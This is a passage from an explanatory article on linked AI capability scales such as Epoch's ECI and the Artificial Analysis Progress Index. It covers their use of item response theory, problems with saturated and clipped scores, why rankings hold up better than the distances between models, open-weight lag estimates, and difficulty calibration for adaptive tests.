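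Ghosh and colleagues compared these rankings with the order of average scores on four existing leaderboards, and the two agreed closely even with 95% of the results missing. That saves a lot of testing, but because the target was again the old average, it doesn't show that the method can separate models with tied averages. Their guarantee of accurate rankings from little data also assumes that comparisons are chosen at random, while on real leaderboards developers often decide which tests to run. A ranking also discards the size of each win, so a narrow numerical lead counts as much as a huge one.

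The Progress Index is another linked scale. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an item response theory estimate of general capability across the company's evaluations.

### Saturated tests make weak links

*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* calls the index "saturation-proof" because it can still compare models after individual benchmarks saturate. It can do this only while the best models get middling scores on other benchmarks.

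Near the ceiling, tiny differences in score imply large differences in ability. In the formula, a rise from 99% to 99.5% takes as much extra ability as a rise from 50% to 67%, but on a 200-question test it amounts to only one more correct answer. Epoch AI allows for this noise by giving such scores less influence, and it includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

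A perfect score causes a further problem, because the formula reaches 100% only at infinite capability. Epoch AI replaces every score above 99.9% with 99.9%. Taken alone, a perfect score on ARC-AGI would then put a model about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, compared with 44 points if the limit were 99.99%. The model's other scores lower the estimate, but the choice of limit still matters, as Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

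### The order is safer than the distances

Linked scales can rank models in the same order but differ in how far apart they place them. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used a linked scale to estimate how fast the price of AI falls at constant quality, and found a fall of 0.73 log points a year, which roughly halves the price. Zhu then left out the benchmarks whose questions had probably leaked into training data. The models' order hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions. But the estimate changed by 0.49 log points, two thirds of its original size, because it depends on the distances between models, which had shifted.

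*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index in a way that largely avoids this problem. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model with 337. A 31-point gap is hard to interpret, so Raschka looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached Kimi's score. Claude Fable 5.1 had done so 93 days earlier. The lag was 177 days for Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, which scored 323.

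Stretching or squeezing the scale would not change these lags, because they depend only on the models' order and on dates. But a small change in a model's score can still make them jump. For example, if Kimi's true score were slightly higher than Fable 5.1's, the matching date would move to the release of the next better model.

### When one number does not fit

Both the ECI and the Progress Index sum up a model in one number, which hides uneven results like those of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi led on Terminal-Bench 4.0 when Artificial Analysis tested it, but it scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, against 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. If a single ability determined both results, a model 31 points behind on one test should not lead on the other. Kimi's score on a one-number scale has to fall somewhere between the levels its two results suggest.

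Using more than one ability score can describe a model better. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three to explain most of the differences between models on safety tests: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* audits benchmarks question by question to find out which abilities they measure. But estimating more scores takes more data. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results with several abilities per benchmark than with one. They also got worse results with a single ability across all six benchmarks, so they used a separate score for each benchmark.

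### New kinds of model and missing hard questions

A question's estimated difficulty depends on which models were used to calibrate it. A long multiplication is hard for a model that has to work it out in text and easy for one that can run a program. If the calibration used only models of the first kind, an adaptive test would overestimate the ability of a model of the second kind that answered correctly.

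One alternative is to judge difficulty from the question itself. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* describes ADeLe, which labels each question with its demands on dimensions such as logical reasoning. Its predictions of which questions a model would answer correctly were about as good as other methods' or better, and they held up significantly better in situations unlike those it had learned from.

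No selection method can make up for a lack of hard questions in the pool. If the best models answer even the hardest questions correctly 99% of the time, an adaptive test will need about 25 times as many questions as it would if they were well matched to the models.

A pool can also contain questions that no earlier model has answered correctly. Hofmann and colleagues point out that these all get the same maximum difficulty, because the data don't distinguish between them. A model stronger than all its predecessors is soon given these questions, and its score doesn't reflect which of its correct answers are more impressive. Some of the questions may also have wrong answer keys, since in the old results these would look the same as very hard questions. The MMLU experiment had almost no labelling errors, but that may therefore not hold for such a model. Hofmann and colleagues recommend regularly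 updating the difficulty estimates with new results, but those become available only after strong models have taken the test.
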